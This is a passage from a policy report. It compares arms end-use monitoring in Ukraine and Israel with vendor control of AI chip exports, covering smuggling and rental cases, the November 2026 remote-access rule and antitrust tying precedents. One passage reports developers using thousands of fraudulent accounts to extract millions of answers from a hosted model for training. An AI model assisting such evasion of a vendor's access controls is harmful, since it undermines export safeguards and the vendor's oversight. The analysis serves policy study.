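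The database marks an item as delinquent, or "overdue," if nobody has counted it within 90 days of its entry or within a year of the last count. An overdue item is not necessarily missing, as it could be in a Ukrainian warehouse, in use at the front, or already fired. The inspector general did not try to establish whether anyone had diverted weapons, and left allegations of crime to its investigators.

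The auditors also drew a statistical sample of 303 items from the database and found that 192, or 63%, were overdue on 1 April 2023. American staff had inventoried 62 of the 303, most of them at supply hubs in a neighbouring country before the items crossed the border. Ukrainian soldiers had inventoried another 73.

The reasons were mostly practical. The American embassy in Kyiv closed in February 2022, and when staff returned, they could travel only to safer parts of the country. In March 2023 the embassy's defence office had one American official and three local employees at the hubs. The Ukrainians had ten barcode scanners, but none at the front, where soldiers were using up the weapons. Until December 2022 the Pentagon also had no procedure for enhanced monitoring in a war zone.

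It then adopted a procedure that let Ukraine report its own inventories. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that 12% of the items were overdue by May 2024, down from 60% a year earlier, even though their total value had risen to $2.61 billion. American staff had also improved their methods, but much of the progress came from accepting Ukraine's own reports. This was reasonable during a war in which Ukraine badly needed American weapons and had good reason to keep its supplier happy, but the arrangement would be weaker with a buyer that had something to hide.

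Weapons that reached Ukraine through other countries were harder to track. The database had no inventory data for 30% of these weapons. The State Department had approved the transfers, but no agreement required anyone to notify embassy staff in the sending and receiving countries.

In Israel, the records got worse. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) examined the same tier of weapons. Noury (2025), in *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked*, reported that the Pentagon had kept records for 69% of them before the war in Gaza but for only 44% by November 2024. Dayton Daily News specified that the 44% referred to weapons available for inspection, so combat use of the others does not fully explain the gap. The auditors blamed a staff shortage and changed conditions in Israel.

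Between October 2023 and April 2024, officials also failed to track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, because Israel had already sent much of the equipment into operations. In both countries, monitoring was weakest when weapons were moving quickly and fighting put inspectors at risk, which is probably also when weapons are easiest to lose or steal.

### Custody and misuse

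A complete inventory would show whether Israel or Ukraine still had its missiles. Records might show that soldiers had fired a missing one, but not the target. GAO reported in 2022 that the Pentagon's monitoring was not designed to detect whether buyers used weapons for unauthorised purposes, although the law requires the programme to give reasonable assurance, as far as practicable, that they do not. GAO recommended an evaluation, and two years later Pentagon officials said they were working with the State Department on a study.

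The government therefore depends partly on others to report misuse. In its 2025 audit, GAO examined a Pentagon list of 158 possible violations of all kinds, most of which had reached State since 2019. Embassy staff had found many of them. At least 12 came from news organisations or social media, 15 from the buyers themselves and two from intelligence. Since 2023 State has had a separate procedure for reports that a foreign force may have harmed civilians with American weapons, but someone still has to make the report. Microsoft likewise learned from the Guardian what an Israeli unit was storing on its cloud.

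State then did little with much of what it learned. Of the 158 cases, 53 were still open in February 2025, and State had known about 23 of those for more than three years. Another 76 cases were listed without any status or findings. Since 2019 State has reported three violations to Congress, and it could not show that it had considered whether most of the others met the legal criteria for reporting.

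Some of the neglected cases were serious. In 2022 the State Department learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The department had the missile's serial number. The list showed the case as closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO he had not investigated it. Another official did not remember a 2020 report that a terrorist organisation had received an American military vehicle.

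GAO also studied 12 incidents more closely, choosing them to show a variety of problems, so they do not represent all buyers. While the incidents were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved. A minor or unproven violation would be a poor reason to stop selling arms to an ally. But the State Department had no record of its findings or actions for ten of the 12 incidents, so officials considering a new sale could not easily have learned what came of the earlier incident.

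In one of the two documented cases, DSCA reported that a buyer might be using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. State decided that this was not a violation because the sales agreement had never clearly defined the permitted uses.

Diplomatic concerns can also discourage reporting. A Pentagon official told GAO that embassy staff might not tell State about badly secured night-vision devices, for fear of upsetting relations with the host country. Others preferred to get a missing lock fixed quietly before reporting it. This may well be the fastest solution, but it leaves State with an incomplete record of how reliable the buyer is.

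The programme did sometimes have an effect. In one case, the State Department confirmed that a country had transferred American equipment without permission. It then paused security assistance to that country and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there.

### Weapons that need their supplier

Suppliers of advanced weapons have another kind of leverage over buyers, because the weapons need spare parts, software and expert maintenance for as long as they are in service. But a determined buyer can manage for a long time without the supplier's help, as Iran has with its F-14 fighters.

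The United States delivered 79 F-14s to Iran in the 1970s, when the Shah was an ally, and cut off support after the 1979 revolution. Iran flew them throughout its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988. It stripped some aircraft to repair others, learned to make parts, and bought others through smugglers. The US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, and the Pentagon stopped selling surplus parts for them in January 2007 for fear that they would reach Iran. In June 2025, 46 years after the cut-off, the Israeli military said it had hit two F-14s at an airport in Tehran. It is unclear whether those two could still fly.

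The cut-off weakened Iran's air force. Many of the jets were out of action at any given time, and outsiders could only guess how many were usable. But it gave Washington no say over individual missions. The United States also broke its own arms embargo in 1985 and 1986, when the Reagan administration secretly sold Iran anti-tank missiles and parts for air-defence missiles in what became the Iran–Contra affair.

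The F-35, which more than a dozen allied countries fly or have ordered, depends much more on its supplier. Most users draw spare parts from a shared pool that the United States manages. The aircraft also needs regular software upgrades and "mission data files", which help its sensors recognise enemy radars and missiles. Laboratories in the United States produce most of these files. Maintenance is difficult even for the Americans. GAO reported in 2023 that only about 55% of the US military's F-35s were fit for at least one of their missions, and that more than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair.

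In March 2025 the Trump administration briefly stopped sending weapons and intelligence to Ukraine, and European politicians began to ask whether it could also ground their F-35s. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence electronics company, told the newspaper Bild that a kill switch was "more than just a rumour". He added that Washington could ground the jets more easily by cutting off the system pilots use to plan missions. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that any kill switch existed, and Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft.

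Both sides were partly right. Nobody has publicly shown that the United States can stop an F-35 in the air or prevent one from taking off. But if it withdrew its support, customers would run short of parts, and their jets would gradually become worse at recognising new threats. In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that an F-35 could be "jailbroken" like an iPhone. He did not explain how, and customers would still need spare parts.

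The supplier has the most power before delivery. When Turkey began receiving a Russian air-defence system in 2019, the United States expelled it from the F-35 programme and kept the jets Turkey had ordered. Favoured customers can also negotiate more independence. Israel, for example, is allowed to install some of its own electronics in its F-35s and do more of its own maintenance than most other buyers. The supplier therefore has the least control over the customers it trusts most, which is sensible while the trust lasts but becomes a problem if the supplier stops trusting them.

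### From weapons to computing

Counting missiles helps monitor their use because the country that holds a Javelin missile is normally the one that fires it, and can do so only once. An AI chip can stay in its authorised rack for years while customers in other countries use it over the internet, so counting chips, like locating them, does not show who is using them. An inspector would learn even less about a model, because copying the weights leaves the original in place.

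Seals are also less useful for AI chips than for missiles. A missile stays in its box most of the time, so an intact seal is good evidence that nobody has touched it. A working chip isn't stored this way, because its owner uses it every day.

Computing is easier to monitor than weapons in some ways. A vendor that runs the service gets records without sending anyone to the site. If war broke out in the customer's country, a cloud company could keep receiving those records as long as the network link and the data centre survived. It could also automatically screen all its customers for signs of misuse that its software can recognise. That would avoid the main defect in Blue Lantern's figures, which come from a small and deliberately unrepresentative group.

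Even self-reporting could be more reliable with chips. A barcode scanner only reads a label, so a dishonest owner could scan labels removed from missing weapons. A chip that supports attestation has to answer with its own secret key. The customer could still collect the replies itself, as Ukraine did with its inventories, but the exporter would have more reason to believe the count.

Vendor checks on AI exports would rest on a different authority from arms inspections. An American officer inspecting missiles acts under an agreement between two governments, and the buyer knows that a refusal could affect its next arms purchase. A vendor has only a commercial contract, unless its government makes inspection a condition of the export licence. A vendor would also have a conflict of interest, like the embassy staff who worried about offending an ally. Under Golden Sentry, at least, one department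 looks for violations and another judges them. An AI scheme could copy this by sending the vendor's evidence to an independent body, like the one CSET wants for location checks, if that body had enough staff to read it.

The contract would also need to define forbidden uses precisely. The State Department could not act on the misuse of the aircraft because the agreement was vague, and "misuse of AI" is much vaguer than the purpose of an aircraft. A rule against training models above a certain size, or against renting chips to companies from a named country, would be easier to check than a general promise to use the system responsibly.

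The supplier's hold over the customer would also weaken at a different rate in each layer. Iran could keep F-14s useful for decades partly because its neighbours' aircraft improved slowly. AI chips lose their value much faster, so a customer that wants to stay near the frontier has to go back to a supplier every few years. This gives the exporter regular opportunities to demand inspections, as BIS did with Chinese companies on the Unverified List. A customer content with an old model has less need to go back. Its chips will eventually fail, but the model does not wear out, and the customer can move it to any supplier's chips that will run it.

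## How have AI export controls been evaded, and would bundles have stopped it?

Chinese companies have got round American AI controls by buying chips through intermediaries, renting chips in other countries, and using models through false or resold accounts. Vendors could probably have prevented most large-scale smuggling by running the data centres themselves. But renting was mostly legal until November 2026, and false accounts are a problem on services that vendors already run.

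### Smuggling, renting and false accounts

Smuggling usually starts with a sale that looks lawful. A company in a country allowed to receive the chips buys servers, and someone then moves them to China. A report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party lists several cases in which the official buyer was a front company. According to the Department of Justice (2026), prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, over chips allegedly worth billions of dollars. A defendant has pleaded guilty in one of the cases the committee lists, which involves at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

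A company can rent chips and use them over the internet without moving them. The researcher Erich Grunewald explains in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that this was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Renting therefore defeated the purpose of the controls without breaking them. The House committee cites reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was using the cloud company Aolani to deploy about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the reported value of Aolani's hardware before the deal.

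Chinese users can use American models without acquiring any chips. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in China, so people there use false identities or buy access from resellers. One wholesaler supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million of model use a day. Getting access this way breaks the vendor's terms, though not necessarily any export rule. The committee wants Congress to treat large-scale copying of a model's abilities as a controlled transfer of technology. It cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese developers had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

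### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Between 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting that Grunewald cites. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees.

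The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 the department's investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS officers inspected the company on 24 June and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Nvidia audited Megaspeed late that year at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips. It later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it hasn't said how many were in those warehouses. Jensen Huang has said the company "counted every one". Bloomberg found that Nvidia had told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware (summarised in Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed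 imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Nvidia declined to comment on this.

Stanciuc also describes the missing 50,000 somewhat differently, as a shortfall in the figure Nvidia gave US officials for chips that Megaspeed had bought through other hardware companies. This might explain why Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be, since checks against an incomplete list would not reveal the chips left off it.

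In November 2025, five months after the ban, Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 more Nvidia chips into Malaysia, according to trade records that Stanciuc cites. They were GB300s, worth about $787 million. Nvidia says the ban has never been lifted, though Commerce has allowed it to send parts and replacements. The chips may have come from server makers, which buy from Nvidia and sell complete machines to their own customers.

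Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. It says the assertions in press reports are "not supported by verifiable evidence" (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe*, 2026). It has hired an American law firm to inventory all its GPUs (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026).

Singapore's police have been trying to find out whether servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia later went elsewhere. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over suspected false declarations, though they warned her for giving them inaccurate information. They are still investigating Megaspeed International and six other people. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) reports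 that Supermicro, an American server maker whose records the police wanted, provided limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to US authorities for help had produced little.

On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, which effectively bars them from buying advanced American chips. One of the six is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The evidence that Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese companies is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it smuggled any.

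### Huang's testimony

Jensen Huang had long maintained that there was no evidence of Nvidia's chips being smuggled into China, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers. Asked about companies that rent out computing power, he said it was hard to know the end users because "obviously they're not my customers".

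Huang said he learned of the government's Megaspeed investigation in 2024. Nvidia later became aware that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). When the State Department checks on exported arms, it counts this kind of refusal against the buyer. Huang nevertheless wrote in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He also wrote that no company could stop smuggling alone, and told the senators that some customers and countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring tool. On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

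### Super Micro and the C4ADS findings

In March 2026 prosecutors charged Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and two associates with smuggling and conspiracy. Prosecutors allege that they diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China and deceived compliance auditors with dummy servers and fabricated documents. If the allegations are true, people on the seller's side helped defeat the compliance checks.

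A Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers in the same case. Grunewald points out that these would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. A supplier could have asked OBON where it planned to install them.

Evertiq and Singapore's government describe other prosecutions in the region. The chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, is also charged with running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. Nvidia had also made Megaspeed a partner, so partner status is poor evidence that a company is safe to supply.

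C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, tracked chips through public records instead of relying on investigators or unnamed officials. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It found only that Megaspeed had an opaque ownership structure and that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

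These records are good evidence that restricted chips reach China, but they reveal little about how many do. The universities paid about $30,000 a chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would have contained around 440 chips, and the two findings together would equal about a third of 1 percent of the value of Megaspeed's imports. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and says its figures almost certainly understate the trade.

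### How much computing power does China get this way?

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. He counts computing power by who uses it, so a chip in Malaysia that Alibaba rents is part of China's total. In outline,

share = (smuggled + rented) ÷ (smuggled + rented + lawfully imported + Chinese-made),

with each kind of chip weighted by its performance.

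Every term in this sum is uncertain. The House committee cited reports that more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips could reach Chinese companies under new licences, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026. Figures for smuggling come largely from individual cases. In the biggest case he cites, The Information reported, based on two people who know Alice Huang, that she helped arrange shipments through which Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Some of these may also be counted in Megaspeed's 136,000. Grunewald and Tim Fist earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025).

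Such errors change the share less than one might expect. If China has 100 units of lawfully imported and Chinese-made computing power and 90 units of smuggled and rented power, the share is 90 ÷ 190, or 47%.

| Smuggled and rented power | Share of China's total |
|---|---|
| 45 units (half as much) | 31% |
| 90 units | 47% |
| 180 units (twice as much) | 64% |

Even if the estimate of smuggled and rented computing power were wrong by a factor of two, the controls would still be failing to keep a large amount of it from Chinese companies. But the combined figure doesn't show how much they obtained illegally, since renting was legal for most of this period.

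### The November 2026 rule

The government restricted renting with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS issued it at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule has two main licence requirements, one based on the data centre's customers and the other on its location.

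The customer test covers companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to these companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator may need the licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, because it considers them less dangerous.

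The location test requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. The American company would still need a licence under the customer test to supply large amounts of computing power to Alibaba.

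This exemption is the closest current American export law comes to favoring vendor-run exports, and it gives IFP part of what it wanted. But eligibility depends on where a company has its headquarters. The company doesn't have to run the machines itself or keep particular logs, and a Malaysian operator doesn't qualify even if its records are excellent.

The customer test depends on what the exporter knows. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a company can't safely ignore obvious warning signs. The rule also requires data centres and exporters to investigate who owns their customers. But a front company with convincing documents could still get through. BIS's main threat against an uncooperative data centre is to cut off future chips, which will worry a growing cloud company more than one that already has all the chips it wants.

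### What would vendor control have changed?

If Megaspeed's chips had sent regular signed reports to Nvidia, Nvidia would have had a running count of the chips that were switched on and connected, and could have asked much sooner why 50,000 others were not reporting. The reports would not have shown whether those chips were in a warehouse or in China. Nvidia would also have needed a complete list of the chips Megaspeed had bought, including those from server makers, and it apparently had no such list.

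Had Nvidia or an American cloud company run the data centres, Megaspeed would never have taken delivery of the chips. An operator would know within days if thousands of its machines were missing. It could also check the power supply. An eight-chip server of the H100 generation draws about 10 kilowatts, so 50,000 working chips would need

50,000 ÷ 8 × 10 kilowatts = 62,500 kilowatts,

or roughly 60 megawatts before cooling. A thief could still bribe staff or steal some servers, but hiding a loss on this scale would be very difficult.

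The vendor would have to operate the data centre itself, though, rather than hire a local company to do it. Megaspeed was an official Nvidia partner, the sort of company a vendor might hire to run a data centre in Southeast Asia, and the American AI Exports Program allows such local partners. If the vendor handed the servers to a company like Megaspeed, its control over them would be only nominal.

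Vendor control would have done little about Megaspeed's rentals to Alibaba while they were legal. An American operator would have known who the tenant was but might have welcomed the business. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese institutions had sought access to restricted chips through Amazon's cloud and its rivals, which was also legal. Under the new rule, a vendor-run data centre could check the tenant's ownership, measure its use and close its account. Telemetry from the chips alone would not reveal that Alibaba was the tenant.

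In the Super Micro case, signed reports might have helped most, because a dummy server can fool an auditor who counts boxes but can't sign a report as a genuine Nvidia chip would. The reports would have to go to someone other than the people accused of arranging the fraud. If Super Micro had been the vendor in charge of monitoring, its co-founder might have been able to interfere with the evidence. If the vendor had to run the data centre itself, it would have needed a real building in Thailand with 100 megawatts of power before it could install anything.

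Telemetry would be much less useful for the small deals that C4ADS found. The 50 shipments averaged about $268,000, enough for only a handful of servers each, and a few chips that stopped reporting would be hard to distinguish from ordinary breakdowns. A vendor could prevent such deals by refusing to let any customer take possession of a chip, but this would deny hardware to thousands of honest universities and businesses, and it would not recover the chips that vendors have already sold.

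Chinese developers have used false accounts to obtain millions of answers from Anthropic's model, even though Anthropic runs the model itself. More of them would probably try this if vendors closed the hardware routes and they could no longer get chips. Access to a model is less useful to them than a data centre, because they can't use it to train their own model directly and the vendor can keep closing their accounts. But they can still use the answers they have collected as training data after the vendor closes the accounts.

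### The vendor's conflict of interest

All these forms of vendor control depend on a company investigating its own customers. Megaspeed imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips, so if Nvidia had found that Megaspeed was a smuggler, it would have lost a major customer and undermined Huang's public claim that there was no evidence of smuggling.

Nvidia's contacts with officials show the difficulty of relying on a vendor to monitor its own customers. In late summer 2025 its general counsel, Tim Teter, called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of chip export controls. Teter asked whether the Bureau of Industry and Security had a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia's customer Megaspeed. Commerce later paused its inquiry into Megaspeed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026)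 attributes the pause to the Justice Department, which says it took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June inspection. There is no public proof that Teter's call influenced the pause, but an independent inspector would have no commercial reason to ask the government about the detention of a customer's chief executive.

Nvidia has also given different accounts of when and why it stopped dealing with Megaspeed. It now says it banned sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. In November 2025, it told Bloomberg it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told it did not. A person familiar with a call in about August 2026 said Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. As of 10 November 2026, Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner.

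Smugglers have evaded AI export controls by buying restricted chips through shell companies and intermediaries in third countries, then shipping them to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China this way in 2024. Chinese companies have also legally rented restricted chips in data centers abroad. Bundles in which the vendor keeps control of the hardware and software could make both easier to detect, because the vendor could check where the chips are and who is using them. They would probably not have stopped all evasion, since customers could still hide their identities and smugglers could still get chips sold outside the bundles.

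Nvidia has some reasons to be strict with buyers. A serious export violation could bring heavy penalties and new restrictions on its whole business. When chips are scarce, it may also lose little money by turning away a suspicious buyer, because it can sell to someone else. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a step the government could have taken much sooner.

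The law also gives vendors mixed incentives. A company that sells chips in good faith is in a much safer legal position than one that had reason to suspect the buyer. Each warning a vendor collects may therefore oblige it to refuse the next sale, which tempts it not to look too closely. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto told Huang that she didn't know whether he had shown "willful blindness" or "just plain incompetence".

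Huang has responded by creating the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and Nvidia's board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. These changes may improve Nvidia's checks, but everyone involved still works for the company or sits on its board. The *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Tim Scott asking whether such companies could handle sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". CSET's proposal to have a certified third party run the location checks would provide some of that oversight. For a vendor-run data centre, the third party would also need the customer records and the power to report a suspicious tenant without asking the vendor first.

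## What do the tying cases say about bundling and lock-in?

Competition authorities have dealt with vendor-controlled machines for more than a century. Makers of shoe machinery, punch-card tabulators and carton-filling lines refused to supply one product without another, and several argued that they had to control what customers did in order to keep the machines safe or reliable. Courts have occasionally accepted this argument, but more often they have found that the seller could instead have published the standard that other companies' products had to meet. A company that sold AI chips only with its own cloud service and model would face the same objection, although for exports mostly in the buyer's country.

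### The American test

Lawyers call the product that customers want the tying product, and the one they must take with it the tied product. The leading American case concerns a hospital near New Orleans that required surgical patients to use anaesthetists from a single firm. Edwin Hyde, an anaesthetist whom the hospital had turned away, sued. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jefferson Parish Hospital District No. 2 et al. v. Hyde* (1984) explains when a tie is illegal "per se", which means that a court condemns it without studying its actual effect on the market. The person suing has to show four things:

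1. The products are separate. This depends on whether enough customers want to buy them separately. Two products can be separate even if one is useless without the other.
2. The seller makes customers take both.
3. The seller has enough market power over the tying product to force them.
4. The tie affects a substantial amount of trade in the tied product.

Hyde lost because about 70% of patients in the parish went to other hospitals, so the hospital he sued could not force its choice of anaesthetist on them. A plaintiff who can't prove market power may still win under the "rule of reason" by showing that the tie unreasonably harmed competition, but Hyde had no such evidence.

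An AI bundle would easily meet the first condition, since companies now buy chips, cloud services and models separately. Market power would be harder to prove against most vendors, though Nvidia is an exception. According to Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), China's competition regulator put Nvidia's share of the world market for GPU accelerators at 90 to 95%. No model developer dominates its market to that extent. A vendor's patents would not be enough to prove market power, because the Supreme Court decided in 2006 that courts should no longer presume that a patent confers it.

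Four of the nine justices in Hyde's case wanted to abandon the per se rule and weigh the harms and benefits of every tie. Many economists agree. In *Untying the Knot*, Evans (2006) argued that the academic literature offered virtually no support for treating ties as illegal per se, even when the seller has market power.

### Software platforms and the European test

In 2001, the federal appeals court in Washington set aside a trial judge's finding that Microsoft's tying of its Internet Explorer browser to Windows was illegal per se. It did so partly because the separate-products test penalises the first company to combine two things usefully. When carmakers first built in starter motors, for example, people were still buying starter motors separately.

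The court also noted that nearly all of Microsoft's smaller competitors supplied a browser with their operating systems, which a company without market power has no reason to do unless customers benefit. It therefore sent the tying claim back for a trial under the rule of reason, but it limited this approach to software that serves as a platform for other companies' programs. The government dropped the claim later that year, so no court decided whether the tie was lawful. Microsoft still lost on a related charge of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, in part by stopping users from removing the browser.

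A court could look at small AI vendors in the same way. If they all chose to sell only complete systems, that would suggest customers prefer complete systems. If they sold the layers separately and only the dominant company refused to, its refusal would look more like an attempt to shut out rivals.

European Union law forbids a dominant company to abuse its position. In 2007 the EU's General Court upheld a decision against Microsoft for supplying Windows only with Microsoft's media player included. The court looked for two separate products, dominance in the market for the main one, customers' inability to get the main one alone, and a risk that the tie would shut out competitors. A company whose tie meets all four conditions can still defend it by showing an objective justification. Microsoft's player was free, and customers could install others beside it, but the court still found an abuse.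 A vendor therefore can't assume that tying a monitoring tool to its products is safe just because the tool is free, as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is.

### Punch cards as a meter

In the 1930s IBM leased machines that punched data into paper cards, sorted the cards and added up the results. The lease ended if the customer used anyone else's cards. The U.S. Supreme Court's *International Business Machines Corp. v. United States* (1936) records that IBM sold 3 billion cards a year, 81% of the total. Over ten years the cards brought in an average of $3.2 million a year, compared with $9.7 million from the machines.

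The cards also gave IBM a rough measure of how much each customer used its machines. Suppose 1,000 cards cost 60 cents to make and sold for $1. An office that used 100,000 cards a month would pay IBM $40 more than the cards cost to make, and one that used 2 million would pay $800 more, even if both paid the same rent. The economist Ward Bowman argued in *Tying Arrangements and the Leverage Problem* (1957) that sellers often use ties to charge heavy users more, and may have no hope of monopolising the second product. The U.S. Supreme Court cited Bowman when it described this kind of metering in Hyde's case, though it counted the extra monopoly profit as a possible harm of tying.

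IBM let one customer out of the tie. The US government could make its own cards if it paid 15% more rent, which the Court said was worthwhile only if it could produce them for less than 55% of IBM's price. IBM's average revenues give nearly the same figure:

15% × $9.7 million = $1.46 million, or about 46% of the $3.2 million from cards.

The government therefore had to cut its card costs by at least 46% to save money overall. IBM was willing to accept a surcharge, which also suggests that the machines could run well on cards made by others.

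A vendor that runs an AI system for its customers can measure their use much better than IBM could with its cards. It can bill by the chip-hour or by the amount of text a model processes, so it doesn't need a tie to find out how much anyone uses. Customers that own their chips are harder to charge this way, but some safety mechanisms would make it easy. Petrie's proposed licence, which lets a chip run for a fixed number of clock cycles, measures work much as IBM's cards did. A vendor could sell such licences, though a regulator could issue them for free.

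Oversight records are also commercially useful. A vendor that sees a customer's load grow every month knows that the customer depends on the system and might pay more at renewal. Importers that accept monitoring for safety reasons could ask that the records go to an independent body, like the one CSET wants for location checks, or at least that the vendor keep them from its sales staff.

Metering doesn't harm every buyer. A vendor that earns its profit from heavy users can charge less for the machine itself, which might make an AI system affordable for a small country that expects to use it lightly.

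### Can safety justify a tie?

The most helpful precedent for a vendor is *United States v. Jerrold Electronics Corporation*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania in 1960. Jerrold made equipment for community antenna television, an early form of cable in which a tall aerial picked up distant stations and wires carried the signal to homes. In the early 1950s it sold only complete systems, and only to customers who also contracted for its engineers' services. The equipment was delicate and the buyers were inexperienced. A few conspicuous failures could have ruined the company and perhaps the new industry.

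The court accepted that Jerrold had good reasons for the tie when it began, but not for the whole time it lasted. LexPlug's *United States v. Jerrold Electronics Corporation* summarises the rule as being that the justification weakens as the industry matures. Broadcasting Telecasting (1960), a trade magazine, reported that the judge also forbade a contract term that gave Jerrold a "veto" over other equipment. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1961.

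IBM had made a similar argument and lost. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that IBM's cards had to be exactly the right size and thickness, and that a speck of carbon could complete an electrical circuit in the wrong place and cause an error that was difficult to trace. But other manufacturers could make suitable cards, and the government was already using large quantities of its own in IBM's machines. IBM was free to warn customers about bad cards, or to make its leases conditional on using cards that met its specifications. An earlier U.S. District Court (1935) decree had given IBM six months to cancel the unlawful terms and notify every user in writing.

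European courts have been stricter still. Hilti, a Liechtenstein company, made nail guns for the building trade and tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails in them, saying that those nails were dangerous. The EU's Court of First Instance replied in 1991 that Britain, where the dispute arose, had laws against selling dangerous products and authorities to enforce them. The court added that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative to remove products it considered unsafe. Hilti had not asked the British authorities to act, which made its concern for safety less convincing.

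The Tetra Pak case, which the European Court of Justice decided in 1996, is closer to an AI bundle because the company also supervised its machines after supplying them. Tetra Pak dominated the market for machines that fill sterile cartons with milk or juice, and it required customers to use only its own cartons. Its contracts, which varied by country, also included many of the controls an AI vendor might want.

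| Tetra Pak's terms | Equivalent in an AI bundle |
|---|---|
| The customer sends a monthly report | Usage logs or measurements from the chips |
| Tetra Pak may inspect without warning | Unannounced audits of the data centre |
| The customer needs permission to move or resell the machine | Consent before chips change place or owner |
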